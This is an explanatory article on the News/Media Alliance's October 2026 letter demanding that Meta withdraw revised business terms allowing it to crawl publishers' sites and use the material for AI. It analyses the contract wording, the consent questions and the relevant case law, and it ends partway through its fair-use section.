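# The News/Media Alliance's letter to Mark Zuckerberg and Meta's pledge to consult publishers on its commercial terms

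## The publishers, Meta and the contract between them

On October 22, 2026, the News/Media Alliance, a trade group for US newspapers, magazines and news websites, demanded that Meta withdraw its revised business terms. The new terms would have let Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, use software to copy content from the websites of companies that hold business accounts with it. Publishers objected that Meta would be taking their journalism without payment, possibly to build competing products. Meta answered that the update was about collecting accurate information on goods for sale, not about scraping news sites, and that it would not change how the company crawls publishers' sites. Meta delayed the terms by three weeks, promised on October 28 to consult the industry, and on November 5 paused the terms without setting a new date, as Tameez reported in *Meta pulls down controversial terms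 of service* (2026). The older terms remain in force, and the consultation was still under way in early December.

### The Alliance and its members

The News/Media Alliance is a nonprofit organisation in Arlington, Virginia. In *An Open Letter to Mark Zuckerberg* (2026), addressed to Meta's chairman and chief executive, the Alliance's president and chief executive, Danielle Coffey, writes that it represents more than 2,000 newspaper, magazine and digital publishers. She writes that they account for nearly 90 percent of daily newspaper circulation in the United States and for more than 500 magazine and digital-only brands. In the accompanying press release, *News Publishers Deliver Letter to Meta Demanding It Withdraw New Harmful Terms* (2026), the Alliance calls itself the largest trade association in news media.

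The 90 percent figure covers only daily newspapers, so it leaves out weeklies, magazines and online-only publishers. It also measures circulation, which is a poor guide to how many people visit the websites Meta would be crawling. The Alliance can fairly claim to represent most of the American daily press, but its members do not necessarily publish 90 percent of the news that Americans read online.

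The Alliance lobbies on copyright, AI, postal rates and tariffs. It also runs an AI licensing programme for its members, which gives it a direct interest in whether AI companies pay for news.

As head of a trade body, Coffey can speak for its members in public, put their objections on record, press legislators and regulators, and propose talks. Her letter was a demand, not a legal action. Rijo points out in *News/Media Alliance gives Meta until Oct 26 to answer on crawling terms* (2026) that she mentions no complaint to any antitrust authority.

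Nothing in the letter suggests that Coffey can license a member's articles. She writes that Meta may use members' content only where the members have "expressly, in writing, authorized such use". Each publisher also decides for itself whether to accept Meta's terms, because it holds its own accounts and has its own contract with Meta, to which the Alliance is not a party. Coffey gave notice that the members "do not consent" to the revised terms, but it is a hard legal question whether such a notice helps a publisher that keeps using its Facebook Page.

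### What publishers do on Meta's platforms

Meta owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp, Messenger and Threads, and newspapers use them much as other organisations do. A newspaper posts on its Facebook Page, a public profile for organisations. Many of the posts are links, shown with a headline, a picture and a line of description, that take readers to the newspaper's own website, where it can show its own advertisements or try to sell subscriptions. The newspaper may also pay Meta to show a story or subscription offer to people who don't follow the Page, run a WhatsApp channel, or answer readers through Messenger. Organisations do these things through business accounts, which are separate from personal accounts. Almost all news publishers have business accounts, according to *Meta's new terms let it crawl business websites to train AI* (Rijo, 2026).

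Much of the argument depends on how many readers publishers get from Meta's apps, which is hard to determine. Coffey writes of Meta's "massive audience" but gives no figures for its size or for the visits that Meta's apps send to her members' sites. If Facebook supplied one in five of a local paper's readers, closing the account would hurt badly and the paper would have little real choice about Meta's terms, but if it supplied one in a hundred, the paper could leave. Coffey expects the harm to fall hardest on local and independent publishers because they are least able to leave Meta's platforms. That is plausible, since a small paper without a well-known name has fewer ways to reach new readers, but the letter offers no traffic data to support it.

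### The contracts

Everyone with a Facebook account agrees to Meta's general terms of service. An organisation that uses Meta's products for business also agrees to the Commercial Terms, and where the two conflict, the Commercial Terms prevail for business use. ConductAtlas' *Commercial Terms govern over general Terms* (2026), an entry in a database that tracks companies' terms, counts similar clauses on 298 of 352 platforms.

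Meta's revised Commercial Terms define business use broadly. According to Heaton's *Your Facebook page now comes with a licence to your website* (2026), the definition includes running ads or marketing messages, selling or listing products, developing apps, managing a Page, managing a group for business purposes, and using Meta's advertising dashboards or measurement services, all "regardless of the entity type". A nonprofit newsroom with a Page would therefore count, just as a newspaper chain does. So would a publisher that has never bought advertising on Meta, as Kubicki notes in *Meta Commercial Terms allow AI crawling from Oct 30* (2026). In the current terms, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, the licence a business gives Meta also covers content that an agency or service provider posts on the business's behalf.

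Businesses do not sign the Commercial Terms. Meta publishes a new, dated version and says that a business that keeps using its products after that date has accepted it. Section 7 of the revised terms, as quoted by Coffey, requires a business that objects to "stop all access or use of our Products for business or commercial purposes".

The version in force dates from March 6, 2024. Its first section covers what a business allows Meta to do with its material. Rijo reports that the section is four sentences long and concerns only content that the business itself shares, posts or uploads. A newspaper that posts a photograph to its Page has to make sure that Meta may display and distribute it. The section gives Meta no right to collect the full article behind a link, which sits on the newspaper's own server. The revised terms would have added that right in a new paragraph on crawling websites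 linked to a business.

Businesses that buy advertising through Meta's own tools also agree to the Self-Serve Ad Terms, whose current version dates from August 22, 2025. These terms already let Meta crawl advertisers' domains and web addresses, and Southern (2026) reports in *Meta Pauses Its Updated Business And Ad Terms Due Nov. 20* that the permission extends to training. In an earlier article, *Meta's New Terms Expand Crawling Rights Beyond Advertisers* (2026), Southern described the revision as widening rights that ad buyers had already granted.

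A local paper that runs a Page but never advertises has currently given Meta no permission in the Commercial Terms to crawl its site. If the same paper spends $50 through Meta's ad tools to promote a story, it gives that permission under the Self-Serve Ad Terms, and the November pause does not withdraw it. Coffey doesn't say how many members advertise on Meta, but she writes that publishers "generally must allow" Meta's advertising crawler for their ads to work, which suggests that many of them buy ads. A reader who shares the paper's article from a personal account is not covered by either business contract, though ABC News' *Meta delays new business terms after outcry over potential web scraping* (2026) reports that Meta can already use ordinary users' public posts to train its models.

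Meta also has separate terms for product catalogues and for its generative AI advertising tools. The terms for the AI tools date from 2024 and let Meta crawl the web addresses that an advertiser supplies with its ads, but only for use in connection with those ads, according to Mean CEO's *Meta's New Business Terms Let It Crawl Your Website and Train AI*, a post on a blog for startup founders. Meta had planned to fold these smaller documents into the Commercial Terms and the Self-Serve Ad Terms, and the November pause covers all four. The separate terms matter to the dispute because Meta first defended the revision by saying that it merely gathered crawling language from several documents, as Kubicki recounts. That defence has some merit for advertisers, but the permission would have been new for a publisher with only a Page.

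### Crawlers, robots.txt and walls

A crawler is a program that visits web pages automatically. It requests a page from a website's server much as a reader's browser does, receives the text and images, and keeps a copy. This copying is called scraping. The crawler can then follow the links on the page to find more pages, and return later to check for changes. A crawler that follows good practice also includes its name in each request, so the site's owner can see from the server's records which crawler visited.

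Site owners who want to keep a crawler out usually start with robots.txt, a small text file on the website. The file names a crawler and lists the parts of the site that it may or may not visit. A newspaper could let a search engine's crawler visit the whole site, shut out an AI company's crawler, or close its archive to all crawlers. Meta explains in its guide for website owners how to write such rules for its own crawlers, and warns that a change can take up to 24 hours to take effect because a crawler may be using a stored copy of the file.

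Robots.txt is a weak protection because it does not stop a program from requesting a page, and a server with no other defence will deliver the page. Meta's own guide describes the file as a way for site owners to "indicate their preferences" and names circumstances in which some of the company's crawlers may disregard it.

A registration wall requires readers to create an account, often a free one, before they can read an article, while a paywall requires them to pay. Publishers use these walls to earn money and to learn who their readers are, but the walls also hinder crawlers, since a program without a login can retrieve only the headline and perhaps a paragraph or two. The revised terms therefore alarmed publishers as much by mentioning "test credentials", meaning login details that Meta could create for itself, as by the crawling. Meta could use such accounts to get past registration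 walls, and Coffey complains that it has not said whether it would try the same with paywalls.

### Four reasons to copy a page

Meta copies web pages for several purposes, and a publisher may welcome one while objecting strongly to another.

The most familiar way Meta copies publishers' pages is for link previews. When somebody shares an article on Facebook, Instagram or Messenger, Meta fetches the page and stores its title, a short description and a thumbnail image, which it shows to other users in a box. Facebook may have nothing to show if the page does not load within a few seconds. Publishers want this copying because a headline and picture give people a reason to visit their sites.

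A second use is advertising, for which Meta runs a crawler that its guide describes as "improving advertising and other business-related products and services". ABC News reported that Andy Stone, Meta's vice president of communications, gave the example of products for sale on other companies' websites, which Meta wants accurate information about when it recommends ads and content. For a shoe shop, a crawler can check the price and whether the shoes are in stock. Newspapers advertise subscriptions too, but they mostly promote articles, and those ads link to the journalism itself.

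Meta also copies pages so that its AI assistant, Meta AI, can answer questions. A crawler reads pages so that the assistant can find relevant ones when it searches the web, and another program fetches a single page when a user asks for it. Meta tells site owners that allowing the search crawler helps Meta AI cite and link to them. These links have some value to a publisher, but less than a link in a post, because a reader who already has the answer has little reason to click.

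Training a model is the use that publishers fear most. The developer feeds a huge amount of text through the model and gradually adjusts its internal numbers until it predicts such text well. What the model learns from an article then contributes to everything it writes, usually without a link or a visit to the publisher's site. Training is also very hard to reverse. Meta can refresh a preview or drop a page from a search index, but it has no simple way to remove one newspaper's reporting from a finished model. Coffey relies on this when she tells Zuckerberg that the harm from copying would be "practically impossible to undo".

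All four can look the same to a publisher. Its server receives a request with a crawler's name and sends the page, but the publisher can't see what happens to the copy. Meta helps by giving its crawlers different names for different jobs, but the jobs overlap. Its guide describes a single crawler as collecting material both for training AI models and for "improving products by indexing content directly". Coffey objects that the revised terms don't limit what Meta may do with pages that its advertising crawler collects. A publisher that lets Meta in so that its ads will run therefore has to check the contract to find out what else Meta may do with the copy.

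## What the revised terms allowed Meta to do

The crawling clause, in section 1 of the revised terms, has two sentences. The first authorises Meta to copy material from websites linked to a business, and the second lists what Meta may do with the copies. Most of the rest of the document repeated the March 2024 version word for word, according to Rijo.

Stephen Beale of The Steampunk Explorer, a website for steampunk fans, pointed out the new language in October, according to *Meta updates Terms of Service amid concerns around data scraping* (Hutchinson, 2026). The wider argument began later, on October 15, when Nieman Lab, a publication of Harvard's Nieman Foundation for Journalism, reported on the clause. Nieman Lab had asked three legal experts to review the text, and they concluded that Meta could use the terms to argue that it may scrape news sites and train its AI products on the results,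 according to the passage quoted in *Meta’s New Business Terms Appear to Supersede Opt-Outs for A.I. Training* (Heer, 2026).

### Who could crawl, and how often

The revised terms allowed the crawling to be done by Meta itself or by "any entity acting on our behalf", such as a contractor. A publisher that checks its server records for the names of Meta's crawlers might not recognise a contractor's. The terms also did not limit the choice of software, since they listed scrapers, bots, robots, spiders and crawlers only as examples.

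The clause permits Meta to "access, index, cache, analyse, collect, retrieve or crawl" web pages. Indexing means recording what a page contains so that a search can find it, and caching means storing a copy. The seven verbs cover nearly everything a search engine or an AI developer does with a page before using its content.

Meta could also return "periodically" to collect updates. The clause sets no limit on how often Meta can return and no end date for the permission. A shop might not mind, since repeated visits would keep its prices current in Meta's systems, but a newspaper would be giving Meta permission to collect articles it has not written yet. A publisher that licenses its journalism to an AI company would normally agree on a period and a price for this continuing supply.

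### Which pages

Two phrases determine which pages Meta may crawl, and a page needs to fit only one of them.

Under the first, Meta may crawl pages "associated with your products or services", a phrase it does not define. Rijo points out that a retailer could take this to mean its product pages, while a publisher, whose product is journalism, could take it to mean its whole site. The broad reading is the natural one for a newspaper, because its articles are what it offers to the public. It would struggle to argue in court that they have nothing to do with its products. "Associated with" is also loose wording. If a company publishes a newspaper and a separate business magazine, a Facebook Page for the newspaper could allow Meta to crawl the magazine's website too.

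The second phrase extends the permission to pages "made available through your or users' use of Meta Company Products and services". A link that a reader posts on Facebook seems to qualify. The News/Media Alliance therefore reads the clause as covering any article that a reader shares, as well as everything on a publisher's own site. If a court decided that a newspaper's "products" were only its subscriptions and merchandise, Meta could still rely on the second phrase for every article that somebody shared.

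Read literally, the second phrase covers websites unconnected to the business accepting the terms. Suppose a plumber with a Facebook Page posts a link to a newspaper's article about frozen pipes. Under the plumber's contract, Meta would then have permission to crawl the newspaper's page, though the plumber has no rights in the article to give. Rijo found nothing in the documents to explain how a business could grant permission for a site it does not run. The phrase probably has very little force against a newspaper with no Meta account. It has more force against a newspaper that has accepted the terms, since that newspaper owns its articles and would have agreed that readers' links count.

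Meta may take "any content available through" any page within reach. On a news site, this includes readers' comments, agency photographs and wire-service articles, much of which the publisher doesn't own.

### Test credentials

The clause also lets Meta "create test credentials". Software engineers usually use test accounts for harmless purposes, such as logging in to a shop, adding an item to the basket and checking that the payment page loads. Meta may have had something like this in mind, because both it and its advertisers want ads to lead to pages that work.

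The wording covers much more than testing, however. Meta may create the credentials to "access, index, cache" and collect pages, so it could use a login to copy material as well as to check a link. James Grimmelmann, a professor of digital and information law at Cornell, told Nieman Lab that the language would technically let Meta "sign up as a fake user" to get behind a registration wall. Bot Mutiny's *Meta Removes AI Scraping Language From Commercial Terms* (2026), a summary of reporting by Nieman Lab and The Verge, adds that Meta declined to answer when Nieman Lab asked whether it would use the credentials to bypass paywalls.

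The clause more clearly covers free registration walls, since anyone can create an account. Some newspapers with paywalls give every registered reader a few free articles a month, and a program that kept creating accounts could read the whole paper. Others show nothing without payment, and permission to "create" credentials does not obviously include permission to read without paying. Meta could have settled the question by excluding paid content from the clause, but it did not.

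### Uses of the copied material

The first version let Meta use the copies to develop, improve and train the Meta Company Products, its term for all its apps and services. Bot Mutiny notes that Meta's definition includes "AI at Meta". Grimmelmann told Nieman Lab that this version clearly gave Meta permission to train AI on anything on publishers' sites, and possibly to use some of it to compete with them.

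The end of the sentence somewhat supports Meta's later statement that it intended the first version to cover only its products for businesses. "Meta Company Products" is followed by "services and features provided under these Commercial Terms" and under any supplemental terms that apply. If "provided under these Commercial Terms" limits the whole list, the first version covered only those business products. If it limits only "services and features", Meta could have used an article in any of its products. The grammar permits both readings, but if Meta wanted the narrow one, it could easily have made that clear. It rewrote the sentence a day after Nieman Lab's report.

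The revised Section 1 also lets Meta "create derivative works" from material that businesses post on its platforms, which it could already display and distribute. Derivative works are new works based on the original, such as a translation or an altered photograph. Rijo also quotes a new sentence that lets Meta use posted material to "provide, develop, improve, research and maintain Meta Company Products". This sentence looks very similar to the one on crawled material, and the two are easy to confuse.

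### The indemnity

According to a footnote in the News/Media Alliance's letter, Section 6a of the revised terms requires publishers to indemnify Meta, meaning cover its losses, against third-party claims over the use of content on Meta's products. Coffey calls the accompanying guarantee about rights "an impossible warranty".

Her objection would apply, for example, to a photograph that a local newspaper pays an agency for the right to print and show on its own website. If Meta's crawler copied the photograph along with the article and Meta used it in a product, the agency might sue Meta. On the Alliance's reading, the newspaper would then have to pay Meta's costs, although it never posted the photograph to Facebook and had no say in what Meta did with it. The same could happen with a wire story, a syndicated cartoon or a reader's comment. A large publisher could perhaps absorb the cost of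 one such claim, but it might put a small publisher out of business.

It is less certain that the indemnity extends that far. The promise about rights that Rijo quotes concerns "your Content", which section 1 uses to mean material that a business shares, posts or uploads. If a newspaper posts an agency's photograph to its Page without permission, the mistake is its own, and many online contracts would make it pay for the consequences. Crawled material is different because Meta chooses what to copy. The Alliance assumes that the indemnity covers both, but does not quote section 6a to show this. A publisher's lawyer would still worry, since Meta could have excluded crawled pages from the indemnity in a few words.

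### The amendment of October 16

Soon after Nieman Lab's report, Meta removed the word "train" from the crawling clause and replaced the clause's reference to Meta Company Products with "advertising and business products".

Meta revised the terms on Friday, October 16, the date Tameez gives. Heer (2026), in *Meta Revises Its Commercial Terms of Service Again*, quotes a Nieman Lab report from the time that says Meta published the revision that afternoon. Pearl (2026), in *'We’ve Heard You': Meta Tweaks Controversial Website-Scraping Terms Slightly*, also puts it late on Friday and quotes a statement that Meta gave the Mercury News the same day. Bot Mutiny, relying on The Verge, gives Saturday, October 17, which may be when The Verge covered the story.

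The amendment dealt only with uses. Six days later, the Alliance still quoted section 1 as permitting Meta to crawl and to create test credentials. Southern (2026), in *Meta Delays The Terms That Let It Crawl Business Sites*, also found the crawling permission unchanged on October 26, after Meta had delayed the start date.

The Alliance's letter is confusing on this point because Coffey's quotation does not come from either version of the crawling clause. She quotes the terms as letting Meta "provide, develop, improve, research, and maintain Meta Company Products" with publishers' content, and adds that these products include Meta AI and the Muse agent, Meta's AI system for carrying out tasks on the web. The quoted words match a separate sentence on material that a business posts to Meta's platforms. The first version of the crawling clause also contained "train" and "the integrity of", and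 the amended version no longer mentioned Meta Company Products.

Coffey is therefore right about a photograph that a newspaper uploads to its Page, but the quotation does not describe what Meta could do with pages it had crawled. In the next paragraph she quotes the amended wording and explains that Meta had dropped "train". Even so, a reader of both paragraphs could easily conclude that the amended terms let Meta put crawled articles into any of its products, which they did not clearly allow.

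### The four texts compared

The table sets the two contracts in force beside the two versions of the revised terms.

| Text | Who accepts it | Websites Meta may crawl | Permitted uses of crawled material | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commercial Terms, March 6, 2024 | Anyone who uses Meta's products for business | None; there is no crawling clause | None | In force |
| Self-Serve Ad Terms, August 22, 2025 | Businesses that buy ads through Meta's own tools | Advertisers' domains and web addresses | Uses include training | In force |
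| Revised terms, first version, reported October 15, 2026 | Anyone who uses Meta's products for business | Sites associated with the business's products or services, and pages made available through its or users' use of Meta's products | Provide, develop, improve, research, train and maintain the integrity of Meta Company Products | Replaced on October 16 |
| Revised terms, amended version, October 16, 2026 | Anyone who uses Meta's products for business | The same as in the first version | Develop, improve, research and maintain advertising and business products | Paused on November 5 |

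Under the March 2024 terms, a local newspaper that has a Facebook Page and a paywall but has never opened an advertising account with Meta gives Meta rights over the headlines and pictures it posts to the Page, but not over the articles on its own site. Meta's crawlers, like anyone's, can still visit the site's public pages. But if the newspaper sued over the copying, Meta could not argue that the newspaper had agreed to it in the Commercial Terms. Meta would need another defense, most likely fair use, the American doctrine that permits some copying of protected work without the owner's consent. Nieman Lab's experts described the law on fair use and AI training as unsettled.

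The Self-Serve Ad Terms make no difference to this newspaper, because it has never accepted them.

Under the first version of the revised terms, as Meta read them, the newspaper would have authorised the company to crawl its whole site, create logins to get past a registration wall, and train AI models on the articles if it kept running its Page after October 30. Whether Meta could also have gone behind the paywall would have depended on a phrase it refused to explain. If the newspaper then sued, Meta could have cited the contract as a defence before the court considered fair use.

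The amended version changes little for the newspaper. Meta could crawl the same pages with the same logins, but could use the copies only for advertising and business products. At least on paper, this rules out some uses, and Meta could not easily justify feeding the newspaper's council reports to a chatbot meant only for ordinary users. It could perhaps use the restaurant reviews to improve an AI assistant that it offers to restaurants, or use the articles to work out which ads their readers would respond to. The advertising uses should give a local newspaper little reassurance, since it probably competes with Meta for ads from the same car dealers and furniture shops.

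### Meta's account and the lawyers' reading

Meta defended the revision, saying it tidied up crawling language from several documents. Kubicki reports that Andy Stone, a Meta spokesperson, called Nieman Lab's account false and said the update was "not about scraping news sites". After Meta changed the wording, another spokesperson, Daniel Roberts, said that "the crawling terms we consolidated only applied to our ads and business products" and that Meta had now made this clear in the text.

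This has some merit, since advertisers had already granted Meta similar permissions. A lawyer merging several contracts might well have kept the old language and made it a little broader to be safe. But merging the contracts extended those permissions to everyone with a Page, whatever Meta intended. The merged clause also covered more websites, and Kubicki notes that Meta planned to add the same wider permission to the advertising terms.

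Stone and Roberts also told The Verge that "there is no change to how Meta uses web crawlers". That could be true, but it doesn't answer the lawyers, who were describing what Meta would be entitled to do. A newspaper that accepts a contract permitting a crawler's visits may lose its right to object to them, even if the crawler behaves exactly as it did before. Meta would also be free to change what its crawlers do later, without asking again.

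After the amendment, Grimmelmann said the permission to develop advertising and business products was "still broad enough to drive a truck through", a remark the News/Media Alliance quotes in its letter. Nieman Lab reported that legal experts still read the amended terms as allowing broad scraping, possibly even where a publisher's robots.txt file disallows Meta's crawlers.

His criticism looks sound, mainly because Meta never defined "advertising and business products". *Meta to Literally Every Business User* (McKay, 2026) reports that Meta has been promoting Muse to small businesses as an all-purpose agent, which would seem to make Muse a business product. The Alliance adds that the revised terms incorporate a set of tools called Business Agents. Companies develop and improve AI products largely by training them. Meta could therefore argue that the amended clause still allowed it to train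 a business version of Muse on news articles, even though the clause didn't mention training.

A publisher would have a decent reply, because Meta deleted "train" in public, in response to complaints about training, and told reporters it was clarifying the clause's limits. Meta would look bad if it then claimed in court that the deletion had made no difference. Courts also tend to read an ambiguous standard contract against the company that wrote it. The amendment probably did weaken Meta's claim to train its general AI models on publishers' work, but it left considerable doubt about AI products sold to businesses.

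Matt Topic, a media and intellectual property lawyer at Loevy & Loevy and another of Nieman Lab's experts, said it was not clear that a court would enforce the clause. He still advised publishers to assume that a court would. That is a sensible precaution, because wrongly assuming the clause is unenforceable would hurt them more than the opposite mistake.

McKay suggests that Meta, which already scrapes the web on an enormous scale, was using the terms to strengthen its legal position as it bets on AI agents that browse websites. Heer thinks the terms could protect Meta if its fair use arguments fail, since American courts have reached mixed results on them. Both theories fit the text, but neither writer has evidence of what Meta intended. Careless drafting would explain the first version about as well, but it is a less plausible explanation for the amended version, which Meta wrote after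 the lawyers had explained the problem.

### What Meta may still do

The November pause restores the earlier position of publishers that have a Page but don't advertise. Publishers that advertise are less protected, because the Self-Serve Ad Terms, as Southern reported, still let Meta crawl their sites, including for training. That permission covers domains as well as individual web addresses, so a newspaper that pays to promote one article has arguably let Meta crawl its whole site. The pause does spare advertisers the broader permission, which extended to pages that users share. But it leaves an express permission to train in a contract that many publishers have probably accepted. The pause came three weeks after Meta removed the word "train" from the revised Commercial Terms.

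## What the letter demanded and whether it could withhold consent

The Alliance first objected publicly on October 16, the day after Nieman Lab's report. In a statement posted shortly before noon, it called the new terms "outrageous and probably illegal" (News/Media Alliance, 2026). Meta published its amended wording that afternoon, but the change did not satisfy the Alliance, and six days later Coffey wrote to Zuckerberg.

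### Demand, deadline and notice

Coffey demanded that Meta withdraw the revised terms before they were due to take effect on October 30. She also wanted Meta to discuss any future changes with publishers. She wrote on a Thursday and asked for a public answer by the following Monday, October 26, which left Meta little time to do more than accept or refuse.

Rijo noticed that the Alliance, in its press release, called on Meta to withdraw only the crawling provision, whereas Coffey demanded that it withdraw the whole revision. Meta could have met the narrower request by deleting two sentences, but that would have left in place the wider rights over material that publishers post to their Pages.

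The letter also served as a legal notice. Coffey wrote that if Meta adopted the revised terms over the members' objections, the members "do not consent to them and reserve all of their legal rights". Reserving rights makes it harder for Meta to argue later that publishers gave up a claim by staying silent, but it can't restore a right that a publisher has signed away. Meta paused the revised terms on November 5 and kept the existing ones in force, as Tameez reported, so no publisher has yet had to rely on the notice. If Meta returns with different wording, the Alliance would be wise to object again, because Coffey's notice refers to "these revised terms".

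### Acceptance by continued use

Coffey's argument about consent is based on section 7 of the revised terms, under which a business accepts new terms by continuing to use Meta's products and must stop all commercial use if it objects. Heer likewise found no way to opt out short of deleting the account. Coffey argues that publishers cannot afford to leave, so they would be handing over their journalism "under duress".

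Coffey describes section 7 correctly, but it was not new. Under the March 2024 terms, a business already agreed to changes if it kept using Meta's products commercially "after any notice of an update", according to ConductAtlas. Those terms also include the instruction to stop that she quotes, preceded by "please". ConductAtlas' *Stop use option on disagreement with updates* (2026) counts similar clauses on 284 of 343 platforms. Publishers had therefore agreed to this way of changing the contract before the crawling clause appeared.

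It is less clear that a court would let Meta make so large a change this way. According to ConductAtlas, California law governs commercial claims under the existing terms. ConductAtlas also lists a mandatory arbitration clause for US users, so an arbitrator might decide the question instead of a judge.

American courts are reluctant to enforce a change in terms that the customer had no fair chance to learn about. In *Douglas v. US District Court* (2007), a telephone company posted new terms, including an arbitration clause, on its website without telling existing customers. Joe Douglas kept using the service for four years. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, held that the new terms did not bind him, because customers have no duty to keep checking a website for changes.

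Meta's general terms of service promise at least 30 days' notice of most changes, according to ConductAtlas, while the commercial clause mentions only "any notice". A publisher that never heard from Meta could try to rely on *Douglas*, but Coffey's letter makes that harder. She quotes both the crawling clause and section 7, and she published the letter eight days before the terms were due to take effect, so a member that read it could hardly claim ignorance.

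Once a user knows the terms, courts usually treat continued use as agreement. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), Verio, a web services company, collected contact details from Register.com's database every day. Each query result came with terms that forbade using the details for mass marketing, but Verio said it had never agreed to them. The Second Circuit, the appeals court in New York, said Verio had to accept the terms or stop taking the data. It compared Verio to someone who takes an apple from a roadside stand every day, knows the price from the sign, and refuses to pay.

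Publishers have a better argument in *Badie v. Bank of America* (1998). The bank had reserved the right to change the terms of its customers' accounts, and used it to add an arbitration clause through inserts in their bills. The California Court of Appeal refused to enforce the clause. It held that the bank could adjust matters the original contract covered or customers could have anticipated, but could not introduce a wholly new subject.

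The March 2024 Commercial Terms give Meta no rights over a business's own website, so a newspaper could argue that when it agreed to updates, it had no reason to expect one covering articles on its own server. The argument is weaker for a newspaper that buys ads, because the Self-Serve Ad Terms already deal with crawling. *Badie* also involved consumers and the right to a jury trial, which California courts guard closely, so a judge might not extend it to a contract between businesses.

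Walker's *Bright Data v Meta 2026* describes a January 2024 decision against Meta and in favour of Bright Data, a company that scraped and resold public data from Facebook and Instagram. Judge Edward Chen held that Meta's terms bind only logged-in users. Publishers could cite this as a case where a judge refused to extend Meta's contract beyond the use of an account. But the crawling clause expressly covers outside websites, so a judge would not need to extend it.

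### Objecting while keeping the account

*Diaz v. Sohnen Enterprises* (2019) is a serious problem for Coffey's notice. Erika Diaz's employer told staff that they would have to arbitrate disputes and that anyone who kept working would be accepting the new policy. Diaz said she did not agree, and her lawyer then sent the company a letter rejecting the policy and saying she would stay in her job. The California Court of Appeal held that she had accepted the policy by staying. A publisher that objects in October and posts to its Page in November would be in much the same position.

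The notice alone would probably not protect a member that carried on as before. The member could argue that it was posting under the March 2024 terms, which Meta had not ended. But Diaz was also working under an existing contract, and the court let her employer change it because either side could end the job at any time. Meta has similar freedom over a free Page. The member would need another ground for escaping the clause, such as the rule in *Badie*.

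Even so, the notice could be useful as evidence. A publisher that later called the terms unfair could show that it had objected from the start, and Meta could hardly tell a regulator that publishers had welcomed the change.

It is also doubtful that the Alliance can object for its members. It has no contract with Meta, and paying dues does not by itself make a trade group its members' legal agent. A member could authorise the Alliance to object for it, or adopt the letter afterwards, but Coffey names no individual publisher and mentions no such authority. Some members may want Meta to crawl their sites, for example to appear in Meta AI's answers.

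Courts have been strict about who can sue over a copyright. In *Authors Guild v. HathiTrust* (2014), the Second Circuit held that the Authors Guild could not sue over its members' copyrights, because US law gives that right to the copyright owners. A cautious publisher would send Meta its own letter, naming its accounts and websites.

### Duress and one-sided contracts

Coffey writes both that the members "do not consent" and that they would be acting "under duress", which are different legal claims. If a publisher never agreed, it has no contract with Meta on the revised terms. If it agreed under duress, it has a contract that it may cancel, but it has to act promptly, because a court may treat continued use of the benefits, such as running its Page for two years, as approval.

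California courts recognise economic duress when one side's wrongful act leaves the other with no reasonable alternative. In *Rich & Whillock v. Ashton Development* (1984), an excavation firm had finished its work and was owed about $72,000. The companies that owed the money knew the firm might fail without it, and offered $50,000 or nothing. The firm took the money and signed away the rest of its claim. The court set that agreement aside because the companies had refused in bad faith to pay what they owed.

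Meta would be threatening to withdraw a free service it has no general duty to provide, which is a much weaker basis for duress. In *Levitt v. Yelp* (2014), business owners accused Yelp of hiding good reviews to push them into buying ads. The Ninth Circuit found no extortion under California law, partly because the owners had no right to have Yelp display those reviews. Extortion and duress are separate claims, but the reasoning would help Meta because it lets a company bargain hard over a benefit it may lawfully withhold. Publishers would have to show that Meta's demand was itself wrongful, for example under competition law.

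Newspapers would also have to prove that they could not leave Meta's apps. Coffey's letter has no traffic figures, so each newspaper would need its own evidence that it could not use search engines or newsletters to replace the readers it gets from those apps.

Unconscionability, the rule against grossly unfair contract terms, fits the publishers' complaint better. A California court can refuse to enforce a term if the weaker party had no real chance to negotiate and the term is unreasonably one-sided. The rule can protect businesses too. In *Graham v. Scissor-Tail* (1981), the successful concert promoter Bill Graham had to use the musicians' union's standard contract to book almost any major act. The California Supreme Court found that he had no realistic choice and refused to enforce a clause that let the union decide his disputes with its members.

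Critics of the revised terms objected, the Associated Press reported, that Meta would have imposed the update on every business client, willing or not, and paid nothing for what it took. Meta could answer that it provides the Page for free, but permission to copy a whole newspaper, including articles its reporters have yet to write, is a lot to ask in return. A court that agreed could strike out only the crawling clause, so the publisher could keep its account.

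### Other people's work and earlier agreements

Even if a publisher validly accepted the terms, it could give Meta only the rights it held. In *New York Times v. Tasini* (2001), freelance writers had sold articles to newspapers and magazines, which then licensed them to electronic databases. The Supreme Court held that the publishers needed the writers' permission to do so. Similarly, a newspaper that pays an agency for a wire story cannot license the story to Meta unless its contract with the agency allows it.

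Readers generally keep the copyright in their comments and license the newspaper's website to show them. Whether the newspaper can extend that licence to Meta depends on the website's terms. An agency or a reader could therefore sue Meta even if the newspaper had accepted Meta's terms, and Meta might then try to recover its costs from the newspaper under the indemnity.

Coffey also complains that Meta has not confirmed that the revised terms do not affect existing agreements. If a publisher had negotiated a paid licence with Meta for some of its articles, Meta could argue that the later, wider permission replaced it. That argument would usually be weak, because negotiated contracts commonly require a signed document for any amendment, and California courts prefer a specific provision to a general one. A publisher that had promised exclusive AI rights to another developer would have a worse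 problem, since it might break that promise just by keeping its Facebook Page.

### Does any AI use need written permission?

Coffey ends by claiming that it is "contrary to applicable law" for anyone to use members' content for AI unless the members have agreed in writing.

This overstates current law. Copyright does not protect facts, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Feist v. Rural* (1991). An AI assistant may tell a user that the council has raised parking charges, even if the news comes from a member's article, provided it does not copy the article's wording.

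US law requires a written document only when an owner transfers a copyright or grants an exclusive licence, so other licences need not be in writing. In *Effects Associates v. Cohen* (1990), a film-maker ordered special-effects footage without a written contract and paid only part of the price. The Ninth Circuit held that the effects company had licensed the footage by handing it over for use in the film.

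Some members may also have given written permission. Publishers that buy ads have accepted the Self-Serve Ad Terms, which permit crawling and training, and a court could well treat accepting them online as written permission. In *Metropolitan Regional Information Systems v. American Home Realty Network* (2013), the Fourth Circuit held that estate agents could transfer the copyright in their photographs by clicking to accept a website's terms. Meta could therefore argue that advertisers meet Coffey's own test.

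### The fair use rulings

Fair use is a larger obstacle to her claim. A judge deciding whether copying was fair considers its purpose, the kind of work copied, how much the defendant took and the effect on the market for the original. These factors make the outcome hard to predict, and judges have disagreed about AI training.

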